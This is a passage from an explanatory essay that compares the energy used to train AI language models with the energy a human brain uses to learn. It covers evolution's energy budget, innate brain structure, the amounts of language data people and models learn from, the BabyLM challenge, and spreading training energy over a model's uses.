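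Timing provides the other kind of evidence. Suppose a burglar has one hour to pick several very hard locks, and we hear only about successful attempts. Robin Hanson showed that in those successes each hard lock takes about the same time on average, however hard it is, and about as much time is left over at the end. The Earth probably has about a billion habitable years left, out of about 5.5 billion in all. If human intelligence had required seven such improbable steps, only 21% of the planets where it evolved would have reached it this early, and with hundreds of steps, reaching it this early would be extremely unlikely. The model also implies that at most one hard step happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

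How much the lucky steps affect the energy estimate therefore depends on when they happened. If they happened early, in the origin of life or of complex cells, they made the evolution of intelligence rarer in the universe without adding much to the energy needed to get from simple neurons to a human brain. Erdil argues similarly that the estimate needs no correction. He assumes that hard steps are spread evenly over time, which puts the last one about 300 million years ago, and that the abilities behind general intelligence developed within the last 10 million years.

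### What a total for evolution can mean

Even exact estimates of the energy would not show how much of it went into evolving brains. An animal eats to move, grow, keep warm and reproduce. Natural selection acts on the results, but biologists have no way to say what share of the energy in a worm's food should count toward it. A child's food raises the same problem, but the problem is greater for evolution because the same energy also produced every other species. Alexander asks whether Australia's marsupials were necessary for human intelligence, and the same question applies to Cotra's worms, almost none of which were human ancestors.

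The problem is clearest in the widest estimate, which counts sunlight. Mars intercepts about an eighth as much sunlight as the Earth, so over a billion years it has received several hundred million billion times the energy of a training run, yet no brain is known to have evolved there. A company uses electricity for a training run in order to train a model, but sunlight falls on a planet whether or not anything learns from it.

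*Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, the spreadsheet behind Ahuja and Schmidt's figures, calls using all of the Earth's energy "a huge overestimate" for a similar reason. Much of that energy becomes heat, light or motion without processing any information.

The totals can give a loose upper limit on what it would take to produce human-level intelligence by rerunning evolution. Sempere accepts that anyone who did this, or used as much computation as evolution did, would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as humans. Cotra's figure is such a limit, with an uncertainty of many powers of ten in each direction. It does not show that developing the human brain took 2 × 10^27 J in the sense that developing Olmo 3 took 12.3 GWh. Morrison and colleagues could add up the experiments and failed runs for Olmo 3 because its developers ran each of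 them to build a better model.

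## Whether innate structure should be counted

Evolution's energy use matters to the comparison only if evolution gave people something they would otherwise have to learn. A language model starts training with random parameters and can do nothing useful, whereas a newborn's brain already has innate structure, the organization and learning rules that come from its genes rather than experience. If that structure greatly reduces what people have to learn, the 3.5 MWh a brain uses by age 20 covers only the last stage of a much longer training process.

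### Animals that need little practice

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that most animal behavior comes from the genome and not from clever learning methods. His argument has five steps:

1. Many animals behave competently so soon after birth that they cannot have learned how.
2. Much of the right wiring must therefore be in their brains at birth, and it must come from the genome.
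3. The genome is too small to list a large brain's connections one by one.
4. It must therefore contain compact rules for wiring a brain, shaped by hundreds of millions of years of natural selection.
5. Training an artificial network from random parameters therefore has to repeat the work of evolution as well as the learning of one lifetime.

There is strong evidence that some abilities are innate in animals. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders hunt from birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and layouts, and a pup raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. Monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer faces when they first see them. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023) lists similar cases, including turtles that head for the sea after hatching and humans who recognize face-like shapes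 in the womb.

The argument is weaker for people. Zador himself calls humans an outlier because of their long immaturity, and his employer, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, quotes him as saying that humans spend at least ten times as long learning as other animals do. People have to learn algebra and how to write code, which are among the skills on which they compare themselves with AI models.

Zador argues that innate structure provides a scaffold for learning. People have a brain region specialized for faces, but they have to learn which face belongs to whom. He suggests that language works similarly, with inherited circuits that let a child quickly learn the words and grammar of any particular language.

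One part of Zador's essay is out of date. It contrasted children with image-recognition networks that needed about 10 million labeled examples, a number a child could match only by asking a question every few seconds for a year. Language models need no labels in pretraining, because the text itself contains the next token they are trained to predict. They also handle language far better than the networks of 2019, which Zador ranked below a four-year-old. But the first step of his argument doesn't depend on how good AI is, since a colt still walks within hours of birth.

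### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. Each letter is one of four, so it holds 2 bits of information:

3 × 10^9 letters × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits = 750 megabytes (MB)

Zador rounds the human genome's 750 MB up to a gigabyte. Comparisons between species suggest that natural selection preserves roughly a tenth of the genome, or 75 MB, and some of that builds parts of the body other than the brain.

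A list of the brain's connections would be far larger. With 10^11 neurons, it takes about 37 bits to identify which neuron a synapse connects to, since 2^37 is a little more than 10^11. Zador multiplies this by 10^14 synapses and gets 3.7 × 10^15 bits, which does not include the strength of each connection.

| What is stored | Size | Multiple of the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the human genome that selection preserves | about 75 MB | 0.1 |
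| Whole human genome | 750 MB | 1 |
| Parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, at 2 bytes each | 810 GB | about 1,100 |
| List of all the brain's connections | 460 TB | about 600,000 |

Zador says the human genome is at least a million times too small to specify every connection in the brain. That figure is slightly too high for the whole genome but holds for the part that selection preserves. The problem arises only in large brains. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and its genome could hold a complete table of their connections more than a thousand times over.

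By this measure, a newborn inherits at most a thousandth as much information as a large model's trained parameters can hold. The inheritance could still be important, because a short rule can specify a very capable network. Zador's example is a rule to find the network that plays Go as well as possible. Following that rule takes an enormous amount of computation, so its shortness doesn't save energy.

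The arithmetic therefore can't show how much a child still has to learn. The genome might mostly contain rules that wire useful circuits directly, or mostly a good method of learning that takes the child 20 years of brain energy to apply. Zador emphasizes the wiring rules. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) starts from the same limit on the genome's capacity but concludes that learning has to make up for whatever the genome cannot specify.

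### Squeezing a network through a small genome

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which Zador and his colleagues tested whether short rules can produce a network that works without training. They used a large network to perform a task and much smaller networks to represent the genome. Each neuron in the large network had a label, a short string of zeros and ones. A small network took the labels of two neurons and gave the strength of the connection between them, so running it for every pair set the connection strengths in the large network.

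In each round, the researchers briefly trained the large network on its task, then trained the small networks to reproduce the resulting connections. The large network started the next round with the connections that the small ones generated. At the end, the researchers tested the large network with the generated connections and no further training.

| Task | Compression | Score before training | Score of a fully trained network |
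|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Recognizing handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Classifying color photos into ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Playing the video game BeamRider | about 3,500-fold | close to the trained score | |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | 4.9-fold | close to the trained score | |

A network with random connections gets 10% on the first three rows. When the researchers shuffled the generated connections for the digits, the score fell to 10%, so the higher score depended on which neurons were connected and not only on the overall mix of connection strengths.

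These compression ratios are far below the 600,000 a human brain would need, and the tasks are simple. Some of the compression is also unsurprising, because standard methods can remove 90% of a network's connections with little loss. But the minimum size of the small network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons it labels, so in principle larger networks could allow much higher ratios.

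How well compression works also depends on the task and the method. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) compared networks trained on two kinds of problem and found that one kind needed connections that were inherently harder to compress. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) reports that a variant in which the small network specifies probabilities instead of fixed strengths does better at high compression.

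The most useful result for the energy comparison is that a generated network started at a higher score but then improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same score by training. The inherited structure worked like training already completed, which fits the idea that human learning is the last stage of a longer process.

The head start could also carry over to a different task. A network generated for the color photos needed one pass through the data to learn to read house numbers, instead of about 20. But a network generated for handwritten digits learned to recognize clothing slightly more slowly than a network with random connections. Inherited structure saves energy when the new task resembles the ones that shaped it, and it is unclear how closely algebra resembles anything our ancestors did.

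Producing the head start took more training than it saved. For the digits, Shuvaev and colleagues ran 500 rounds, each using a sixth of the training images, for a total of about 83 passes through the data. An ordinary network needed about 20 passes to reach 98% accuracy. Their method was much more efficient than evolution, because it copied what each network had learned back into the "genome", which animals cannot do.

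### Three ways to place evolution

Zador describes evolution as an outer loop that adjusts genomes over generations and learning as an inner loop that adjusts synapses within a lifetime. Training an artificial network has to do the work of both loops, so he suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as "supervised learning". On this view, evolution is a person's pretraining, and childhood is more like the later training that adapts a pretrained model.

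In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy called pretraining "crappy evolution". A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes because evolution built the ability in. Developers do not know how to rerun evolution, so they train a model to imitate documents from the internet, which gives it enough built-in ability for other kinds of training to work. Karpathy also thinks that much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing.

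Patel objected that evolution supplies a method for finding knowledge, not the knowledge itself, and that DNA has no room for the contents of a trained brain. Karpathy agreed that the difference matters. He thinks pretraining both fills the model with facts and builds general abilities, such as picking up a pattern from a few examples, and he would like to keep the abilities and remove many of the facts. Only the part of pretraining that builds abilities resembles evolution, and nobody knows how much of the energy that part uses.

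Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, rejects the idea that AI training will produce human-level AI in the way evolution produced the brain. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he matches the terms differently:

| Human | AI |
|---|---|
| Genome | The code for training and running a model |
| Learning within a lifetime | The training run |
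| An adult's thoughts and actions | The trained model |

This table leaves out evolution because engineers write the learning algorithms that evolution would otherwise have to produce. Byrnes gives two main reasons to expect this to continue. First, engineers who imitate nature study how it works and build their own version, as the Wright brothers did with soaring birds, instead of running a search over millions of candidate bodies. Second, automated search works best for programs that run quickly and are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that labels photos. A learning algorithm has neither property, because it rests on a few general principles and can take weeks to run once.

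Byrnes acknowledges, as a partial exception, that a trained language model can learn from its prompt, an ability it acquired through training without anyone programming it. He doubts that this kind of learning is enough, because it leaves the parameters unchanged, whereas a person keeps building on what they have just understood.

His view of the brain supports his choice of analogy. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, he proposes that more than 90% of the human brain, including the cortex, starts with nothing useful stored in it and learns everything during life, while the rest, including the brainstem, does not. According to Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, he calls the first part the learning subsystem and the second the steering subsystem, which he thinks is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals and rewards that shape learning.

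Byrnes's account is a hypothesis, and it conflicts with Zador's less than it seems to. An animal's steering subsystem could give it good instincts at birth while its cortex still had nearly everything to learn. The two accounts differ mainly in how much of an adult's ability they attribute to each part. Byrnes's is more plausible for language, mathematics and programming, since these abilities vary so much with what a person has studied.

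### How the analogies change the ratio

None of these three was writing about energy use, but their analogies imply different energy comparisons. Olmo 3 is the best test case because its developers reported the energy used for pretraining (1,423 MWh for the larger model) separately from the energy used for the reasoning stages (98 MWh).

| Analogy | Energy counted for the person | Energy counted for the model | Result |
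|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes: a lifetime matches the training run | 3.5 MWh | 1,520 MWh | Model uses about 430 times more |
| Karpathy: pretraining replaces evolution, so leave out both | 3.5 MWh | 98 MWh | Model uses 28 times more |
| Zador: training does the work of evolution and a lifetime | 2 × 10^27 J (Cotra's animals) | 5 × 10^12 J | Person uses about 400 trillion times more |

Karpathy's row is too generous to the model because it leaves out all of pretraining, where the model learns words and facts. A child has to learn these too, and the child's 3.5 MWh includes the energy for doing so. Byrnes's row is too harsh on the model if a newborn starts with abilities that the model has to get from data. The fairest figure for Olmo 3 is probably between 28 and 430, but nobody knows where in that range.

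Zador's row has a different problem, which Quintin Pope raises in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), an essay on whether AI abilities will jump suddenly. When most animals die, everything they learned is lost, and only a slight shift in the population's genes remains. Nearly all the energy that ancestral brains used therefore went into learning that no one inherited. Counting it as training energy for a modern person is like counting all the energy of many training runs whose results were discarded.

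Pope adds that developers do little outer search of this kind. He doubted that all of OpenAI's tuning for GPT-4 used as much computation as the final run. The Olmo 3 records suggest he underestimated development, since Olmo 3's development used more than five times as much energy as its final runs. That ratio is still tiny compared with the one for evolution, which used an estimated 10^17 times as much energy as one brain uses while growing up.

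### Charging both sides for ancestors

Tom's Hardware's objection to Altman implies that a model's total should include evolution if a person's does, because both depend on the same evolutionary past. Some AI designs also draw on biology more directly. Zador points out that the wiring of convolutional networks, which recognize images, was based on the visual cortex, and that reinforcement learning drew on studies of how animals learn.

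Counting this shared past on both sides pushes the ratio toward one, but it does not change the difference. With E for the shared past, T for training and L for a person's lifetime:

(E + T) − (E + L) = T − L

The energy attributed to evolution (E) doesn't affect whether a training run uses a lot of electricity. Whatever E is, Grok 4's training used about 310 GWh more than a brain uses by age 20.

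A narrower version adds to the model's total only the energy people used to write its training data. Patel gives Llama 3's training data as 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. If people wrote 1,000 words an hour, writing the data took 11 billion hours, during which their brains used about 220 GWh and their whole bodies about 1,100 GWh. The brain figure alone is more than five times the estimated 39 GWh used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

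The estimate is rough because the writing speed is a guess and web text includes copies and program-generated pages. But it shows that the people who produced a model's data can account for more of the total energy than the data center. Those people wrote for their own reasons and would have eaten anyway, so training a model did not increase the energy they used.

One argument for counting evolution's energy only toward the human total is that a newborn carries its inheritance in its cells from the start, while a model is exposed to human writing only during training. That is a reason to treat the genome as part of the learner and the text as part of the data, but the text still took energy to produce. Pope describes culture as a way for one generation to give the next better training data. Developers who train on human writing benefit from evolved brains without repeating evolution, just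 as a child does.

### Energy already used and shared by everyone

Even if evolution belongs in the total, one person's share of it has no natural size. Dividing Cotra's 2 × 10^27 J in different ways gives very different answers:

| Who shares the energy | Share for one person |
|---|---|
| No one else | 2 × 10^27 J |
| The 8 billion people alive now | 69,000 GWh |
| The 100 billion people who have ever lived | 5,600 GWh |
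| Every one of the 10^21 animals in Cotra's estimate | 0.6 kWh |

The figure in the third row is 18 times Grok 4's training energy, while the last is less than the energy in a day's food. Each new birth reduces everyone's share, although it does not change what anyone inherited or how well they learn. The same difficulty arises when one training run serves millions of users, but a company can at least count its users.

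Under marginal accounting, none of the energy our ancestors used counts toward a person's total, because no decision today can change it. A child's body also uses energy to copy the genome, but that energy comes from food already included in the 17 MWh for growing up. For the model, the same rule excludes the earlier research and the existing text, so the comparison is between the training run and one upbringing.

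The genome still matters even if evolution's energy is left out. A brain uses 3.5 MWh to reach adulthood, but it starts with innate structure that took hundreds of millions of years to develop, so the figure is not evidence that a learner starting from random parameters could do the same with that much energy. Engineers who wanted to match the brain's energy use might first have to find an equally good starting point. Estimates of the energy needed to find one range from that of a few experiments, if Byrnes is right that the principles are simple, to something closer to evolution's total.

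## How much data people and models learn from

A learner with a good innate starting point should need less data than a model that starts with random parameters, and people do learn language from far less text than models do. By one simple estimate, this difference in data is large enough to explain the whole difference in energy.

### The words a person meets by age 20

Nobody has recorded everything one person hears from birth to age 20. Researchers usually record a child's surroundings for a day or more, count the words in samples and scale up the counts. In a much longer study, Deb Roy of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded his own son at home for about ten hours a day between the ages of nine months and two years.

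*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) uses studies of this kind to set rough limits on how many words people take in. The people around a child produce about a million words a month in talkative surroundings and about 100,000 in the quietest. Someone who reads two or three 100,000-word books a week takes in at least another 10 million words a year.

The Swiss model Apertus 70B makes a good comparison because its developers published the size of its training text. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, give it as 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, which would take a person more than 80,000 years to read without a break. (The conversion suits English. Other languages often need more tokens per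 word, and they make up about 40% of the text, so the true number of words is probably lower.)

| Person | Words met | Apertus's training text as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit, age 5 | 6 million | 1.9 million |
| Upper limit, age 5 | 60 million | 190,000 |
| Lower limit, age 20 | 30 million | 380,000 |
| Upper limit with reading, age 20 | 400 million | 28,000 |

The upper limits include conversations between adults that a child may ignore, and children can learn to talk from much less. Marisa Casillas, Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson (2020) recorded children in a Tseltal Mayan village in Mexico who heard less than four minutes an hour of speech addressed to them, yet began to talk at about the usual ages. Frank adds that a child who hears much less language than others can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

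### Energy per word

Suppose a person meets 20,000 words a day, which is 146 million by age 20. Dividing the brain's energy by the words gives:

20 W × 86,400 seconds ÷ 20,000 words ≈ 86 J per word

Pretraining Apertus used roughly 5 GWh, or 1.8 × 10^13 J. Over 15 trillion tokens that comes to 1.2 J per token, or 1.6 J per word. Per word, the machine used about a fiftieth of the brain's energy. The ratio of total energy is the product of two other ratios:

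energy ratio = ratio of words × ratio of energy per word ≈ 77,000 × 1/54 ≈ 1,400

Training a model takes more energy than a person uses to learn because the model learns from far more words, which more than offsets its lower energy per word. If the model needed only 146 million words, with its energy per word unchanged, training would use 65 kilowatt-hours, less than 2% of what a brain uses in 20 years.

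The example's 5 GWh omits the energy used for cooling, the network and all development. Including cooling and the network might double the figure to about 3 J per word, which is still far below 86 J.

The brain's whole-day figure of 86 J per word is too high for language alone, because the same 20 W also supports seeing, moving and sleeping. Olin-Ammentorp's figure of 6 J per word counts only the energy the brain uses while hearing the word. At the speaking rate he uses, 20,000 words a day take only 100 minutes to hear. By this measure, Apertus's advantage shrinks to a factor of about four. A larger model loses that advantage, because energy per token rises with the number of parameters. Llama 3.1 405B also trained on about 15 trillion tokens and used about 39 GWh, including servers and cooling. That is 12 J per word, which is twice Olin-Ammentorp's figure but a seventh of the whole-day figure.

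Multiplying the two ratios also assumes that they are independent, which they may not be. A training run typically does a fixed amount of computation on each passage, while a person may think about a sentence for a minute, remember it the next day and go over it again in sleep. If that extra work is part of why people need fewer words, a model that learned from 146 million words would have to use more energy per word, and the estimate of 65 kilowatt-hours would be too low.

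### Counting what the senses take in

Words are only part of what a child learns from. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in 2024 that vision supplies far more data than any collection of text. His estimate starts with the two optic nerves, which have about a million fibers each. He assumed that each fiber carries 10 bytes a second and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10^7 seconds:

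2 × 10^6 fibers × 10 bytes per second × 5.8 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 10^15 bytes

He put the text used to train a large model at 2 × 10^13 bytes, a fiftieth as much. In later talks he lowered his estimate of the rate to one byte a second per fiber and raised his estimate of the text, which made the two quantities about equal. He concludes from both comparisons that text alone will not give a machine a child's understanding of the physical world.

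Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology reach a very different number in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) because they measure what people do with the information from their senses. A fast typist types about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Memory champions and people who solve Rubik's cubes blindfolded have similar rates. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits a second, a hundred million times more.

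At 10 bits a second, a person takes in about 4 × 10^9 bits, or 500 megabytes, during the waking hours of 20 years. Apertus's training text contains about 7 terabytes, at one bit per character and five characters per word. By this count, Apertus has had about 13,000 times as much data as a 20-year-old, whereas by LeCun's first count a small child has had 50 times as much as a large model.

The energy per unit of data varies just as much. The table uses about 0.5 MWh for the brain's energy up to age four and, in the other rows, 3.5 MWh for its energy up to age 20.

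| Unit of data | Brain | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| One word heard or read | 86 J | 1.6 J |
| One byte of raw input (sight to age 4, or text) | 0.000002 J | 0.6 J |
| One bit, at 10 bits per waking second or 1 bit per character | 3 J | 0.3 J |

Per byte of raw input, the brain uses about 300,000 times less energy than Apertus's training did. This comparison, in the middle row, favors the brain most, but it means little unless most of those bytes teach the child something. Much of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment before, which is why software can compress video so heavily. LeCun argues that this repetition helps, because a learner finds the structure of the world in whatever stays predictable from one moment to the next.

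The 10-bit figure may instead be too low. It measures the speed of behavior, and a child who sits still and watches a ball roll under a sofa may learn something without doing anything. Measuring how much the brain keeps would settle the matter. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the physicist Rolf Landauer, after whom Landauer's principle is named) used tests of how well people remember pictures, words and music to estimate that an adult has stored about 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes. That is close to Zheng and Meister's scale and far below LeCun's. But these tests measure what people can recall or recognize, so they would miss much of what people learn in order to catch a ball.

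### Blind and deaf learners

Blind children learn language without needing many more words than sighted children, which suggests that vision isn't what lets children learn language from so few words. Erin Campbell and colleagues (2024) compared the vocabularies of 40 blind children with those of several thousand sighted children. The blind children were about half a year behind on average, with wide variation, but knew similar kinds of words.

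Blind children even learn words about seeing. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman's *Language and Experience* (1985) describes a girl, blind from infancy, who used "look" to mean exploring with her hands. When told to look up, she kept her head still and reached upward, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their faces toward the ceiling. She had worked out a sensible meaning from touch and from how people around her used the word.

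Losing sight removes nearly all of the data in LeCun's estimate. The two auditory nerves have only about 60,000 fibers, which would carry 3% as much data as the optic nerves at his rate of 10 bytes a second per fiber. But 3% of 10^15 bytes is 3 × 10^13 bytes, about the size of Apertus's training text, so a blind child is not short of raw bytes either. The number of bytes therefore seems a poor guide to what a learner needs.

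Deaf children provide the reverse test. Those whose parents sign to them from birth learn sign language on about the same schedule as hearing children learn speech, so language does not depend on sound. But most deaf children have hearing parents, and some of these children do not encounter a full language until they start school or later. Elissa Newport (1990) tested deaf adults who had all used American Sign Language for at least 30 years. Those who had started after age 12 made more grammatical errors than those who had started between 4 and 6, and those who had signed from birth did best. The late starters had ordinary sight throughout childhood, so they had received LeCun's full 10^15 bytes of visual data by age four, but this did not make up for the missing language.

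Evidence from blind and deaf people suggests that visual input is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning language. The evidence from deaf people is harder to interpret, because the brain may learn grammar less well after early childhood, however much data it gets. None of this counts against LeCun's claim about the physical world. He often points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and a blind person's command of language doesn't show how much of that skill comes from years of watching things move.

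### Training models on a child's share of words

The BabyLM challenge, an annual research competition, tests how well a model can learn from about as much language as a person encounters. Its Strict track allows 100 million words of training text, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard, and its Strict-Small track allows 10 million. According to the BabyLM website, Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model from 2022, trained on well over 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard.

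Such runs take very little energy. A typical Strict model has 120 million parameters and reads its training text ten times, for a total of about 1.3 billion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that is about 10^18 FLOP, which takes one H100 chip about an hour and a little over 1 kilowatt-hour of electricity. A person who hears 20,000 words a day takes almost 14 years to hear 100 million, the length of the model's training text, and their brain uses nearly 2,000 times as much energy in that time. This comparison doesn't account for how much each has learned.

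*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports the first round, from 2023, in which 31 teams entered 162 models. The main grammar test, BLiMP, uses pairs of nearly identical sentences, one of them ungrammatical, and checks which one a model assigns a higher probability. GLUE is a set of tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. MSGS tests whether a model learns rules of grammar or superficial patterns, on a scale from −1 to 1. The organizers ran Meta's Llama 2 70B, a large model of the time, on the same tests.

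| Model | Training text | BLiMP | GLUE | MSGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT (winner, Strict-Small) | 10 million words | 80% | 74% | 0.29 |
| Best baseline, Strict | 100 million words | 75% | 70% | 0.13 |
| ELC-BERT (winner, Strict) | 100 million words | 85% | 78% | 0.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion tokens | 84% | 84% | 0.26 |

ELC-BERT matched a model trained on about 15,000 times as much text, and the best BLiMP score of the round was about 3% short of human performance. ELC-BERT's overall score also beat Llama 2's, 0.74 to 0.71, but that lead is fragile because it comes entirely from MSGS, a fifth of the total score. On GLUE, the small models had extra training on each task, while Llama 2 was given only a few examples in its prompt. The organizers had also removed test items containing words that were rare in the small training text.

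*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) describes a round that added a collection of captioned images. No entry trained on images beat the organizers' baselines. This fits the evidence from blind children, although it may only show that current methods use images badly. Teams with more computing power scored higher, mainly because they could repeat the same text more often. Since 2025 the organizers have therefore capped the total number of words a model trains on, repeats included, at 1 billion in the Strict track and 100 million in Strict-Small. They consider hundreds of repetitions unlike anything a child experiences.

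Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report results for 32 models trained under the new cap. On the language tasks in Strict, the best entry scored 58.4, below the 63.0 of the best baseline, a version of the previous year's winner. In Strict-Small, the winner scored 58.3, and the best baseline scored 57.3. Some models trained on 100 million words came close to a 70-billion-parameter Llama on BLiMP, but all fell short of both Llama and people on GLUE.

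The 2026 round ends with a workshop in Budapest in late October, so its prizes are still open. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, describe the public Strict-Small leaderboard as it stood on 8 September. Their own model led with an average of 42.25 over nine measures. An automated research system at Zhejiang University had designed and run the experiments behind it. The organizers' plain GPT-2 baseline scored 37.38 in July, according to *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026). The averages hide large differences between skills:

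| Test | GPT-2 baseline | Ten leading entries | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (grammar) | 65% | 67 to 73% | 50% |
| Entity tracking (where things are after several moves) | 19% | 17 to 29% | 20% |
| GlobalPIQA (everyday physical sense) | 35% | 36 to 41% | 37.5% |

A model trained on ten million words learns a fair amount of grammar but almost nothing about tracking where an object ends up after someone moves it, which small children do easily. With 100 million words, its grammar improves. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English grammar score on BLiMP on the leaderboard in early May was 80.75%. That is below the best score of 2023, but the 2023 teams could train on their text any number of times, and the 2026 entries were still coming in.

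A model's test scores depend on which text it is trained on as well as how much. *Different Corpora, Different Skills* (2026) compares small models trained on 10 million words of the BabyLM mixture, which includes speech to children and film subtitles, with others trained on 10 million words from Britannica. The models trained on the BabyLM mixture scored 7 to 8 points higher on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, and 17 to 22 points lower on entity tracking.

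The largest gap is in learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt. The 2025 organizers tried to test their models this way and gave up, because the models had not learned to do it. They cite Catherine Olsson and colleagues, who found that the circuits behind this ability form only after a model has read 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Even the lower figure is more than four times Frank's upper limit on words for a 20-year-old. A child with a few million words of experience can learn the rules of the board game from a short explanation.

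### Choosing what to learn and being taught

A language model learns from whatever text its developers give it, while a child asks questions and gets corrections. A simple example shows how much data this could save. Suppose a lamp comes on at one of 1,000 settings on a dial and stays on at every higher setting. A learner wants to find where it comes on, and each trial shows whether it is lit at one setting. A learner who chooses the settings can try the middle one, rule out half the dial and repeat, finding the answer in 10 trials. A learner who sees settings picked at random needs about 1,500 trials on average to see both the last setting where the lamp is off and the first where it is on. A teacher who knows the answer can show the learner just those two settings.

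Language has no single setting that can be halved, so the savings there are much smaller and researchers have to measure them. *Why Children Learn Language Faster Than AI*, from Neuroscience News, describes a new theory by Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics and her colleagues, in which children's own activity is central to learning language. According to Technology Networks' *Toddlers Still Learn Language Faster Than AI*, children keep creating chances to learn by pointing, crawling and babbling, and they adapt as they go.

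The best evidence that live interaction helps people learn language comes from babies. Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu (2003) had Mandarin speakers read to and play with American nine-month-olds for 12 sessions, about five hours in all. Afterwards, the babies could tell apart two Mandarin sounds that babies who had heard only English confused. Other babies got the same sessions on video or as sound recordings and learned nothing measurable. They heard the same words, so the number of words doesn't explain the difference.

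Models also benefit from choosing what they learn from, though less than people do. Charpentier and colleagues found that selecting a model's next training text based on its own uncertainty worked better than having people order the text from easy to hard. Teaching has had mixed results. In the winning entry to the 2025 track for interactive learning, a student model wrote stories and a Llama model scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. With fewer than a million words of this practice, the student improved at storytelling and entity tracking about as much as it would have from 100 million tokens of ordinary text. However, its overall average was 37.6, compared with 37.3 for the baseline.

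Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, dropped the separate track for 2026, partly because no entry in it had beaten the models in the Strict track. Entrants can still use a teacher model, and the text it writes counts toward their data limit. The trillions of tokens the teacher was trained on do not count, which is like leaving the energy used to raise a schoolteacher out of the energy a pupil uses to learn.

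## Spreading training energy over copies and uses

A schoolteacher can teach thirty pupils at once, but each pupil still has to do the learning. Developers can copy a trained model onto as many servers as they like, and every copy starts with whatever the training run put into its parameters. The energy of one run can therefore be divided among all the answers the copies give. This is amortization, which accountants also use to spread the price of a machine over the goods it makes:

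energy per use = training energy ÷ number of uses + inference energy per use

A 310 GWh training run works out to 0.31 Wh per query if the model answers a trillion queries and 3.1 Wh if it answers 100 billion. Adding Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh for inference gives a total of 0.65 Wh or 3.4 Wh per query.

Inference has used more energy in total than training did once the model has answered about 910 billion queries (310 GWh ÷ 0.34 Wh per query). ChatGPT users were sending a billion messages a day in early 2025, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate the model would take two and a half years to answer that many.

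### A person's learning energy per hour of work

People also spread the energy they use to learn over later work. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours, so the 3.5 MWh that a brain uses by age 20 comes to 44 Wh per hour worked. A model that took 310 GWh to train reaches the same figure after doing work that would have taken people about 7 billion hours. That is about 88,000 careers, the same as the ratio of the model's training energy to the brain's energy use by age 20.

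| Learning energy to age 20 | Hours it is spread over | Energy per hour | Work needed for 310 GWh to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, 3.5 MWh | 80,000 working hours | 44 Wh | 7 billion hours |
| Whole body, 17 MWh | 80,000 working hours | 210 Wh | 1.5 billion hours |
| Brain, 3.5 MWh | 350,000 waking hours, ages 20 to 80 | 10 Wh | 31 billion hours |

The last row is there because people also use their childhood learning outside paid work, for instance to raise their own children.

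A very popular model could do seven billion hours' worth of human work. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky. If each of them got ten minutes' worth of human work from the same model every week, it would reach that total in 42 weeks. A model with 50 million such users would take 16 years.

So far this counts only the energy for learning, but people and models also use energy to do the work. Let p be a person's total energy per working hour, and i the model's inference energy for the same amount of work:

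hours to break even = training energy ÷ (p − i)

If i is larger than p, the model never breaks even. A brain runs day and night, so over a 40-year career it uses 7 MWh, or 88 Wh per working hour. Adding the 44 Wh for learning makes p about 130 Wh for the brain, compared with about 650 Wh for the whole body. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of inference energy, gives 150 Wh for one task delegated to an AI agent, a program that works through many steps on its own. If that task would take a person an hour, the model never breaks even against the brain, but it does against the whole body after about 620 million hours.

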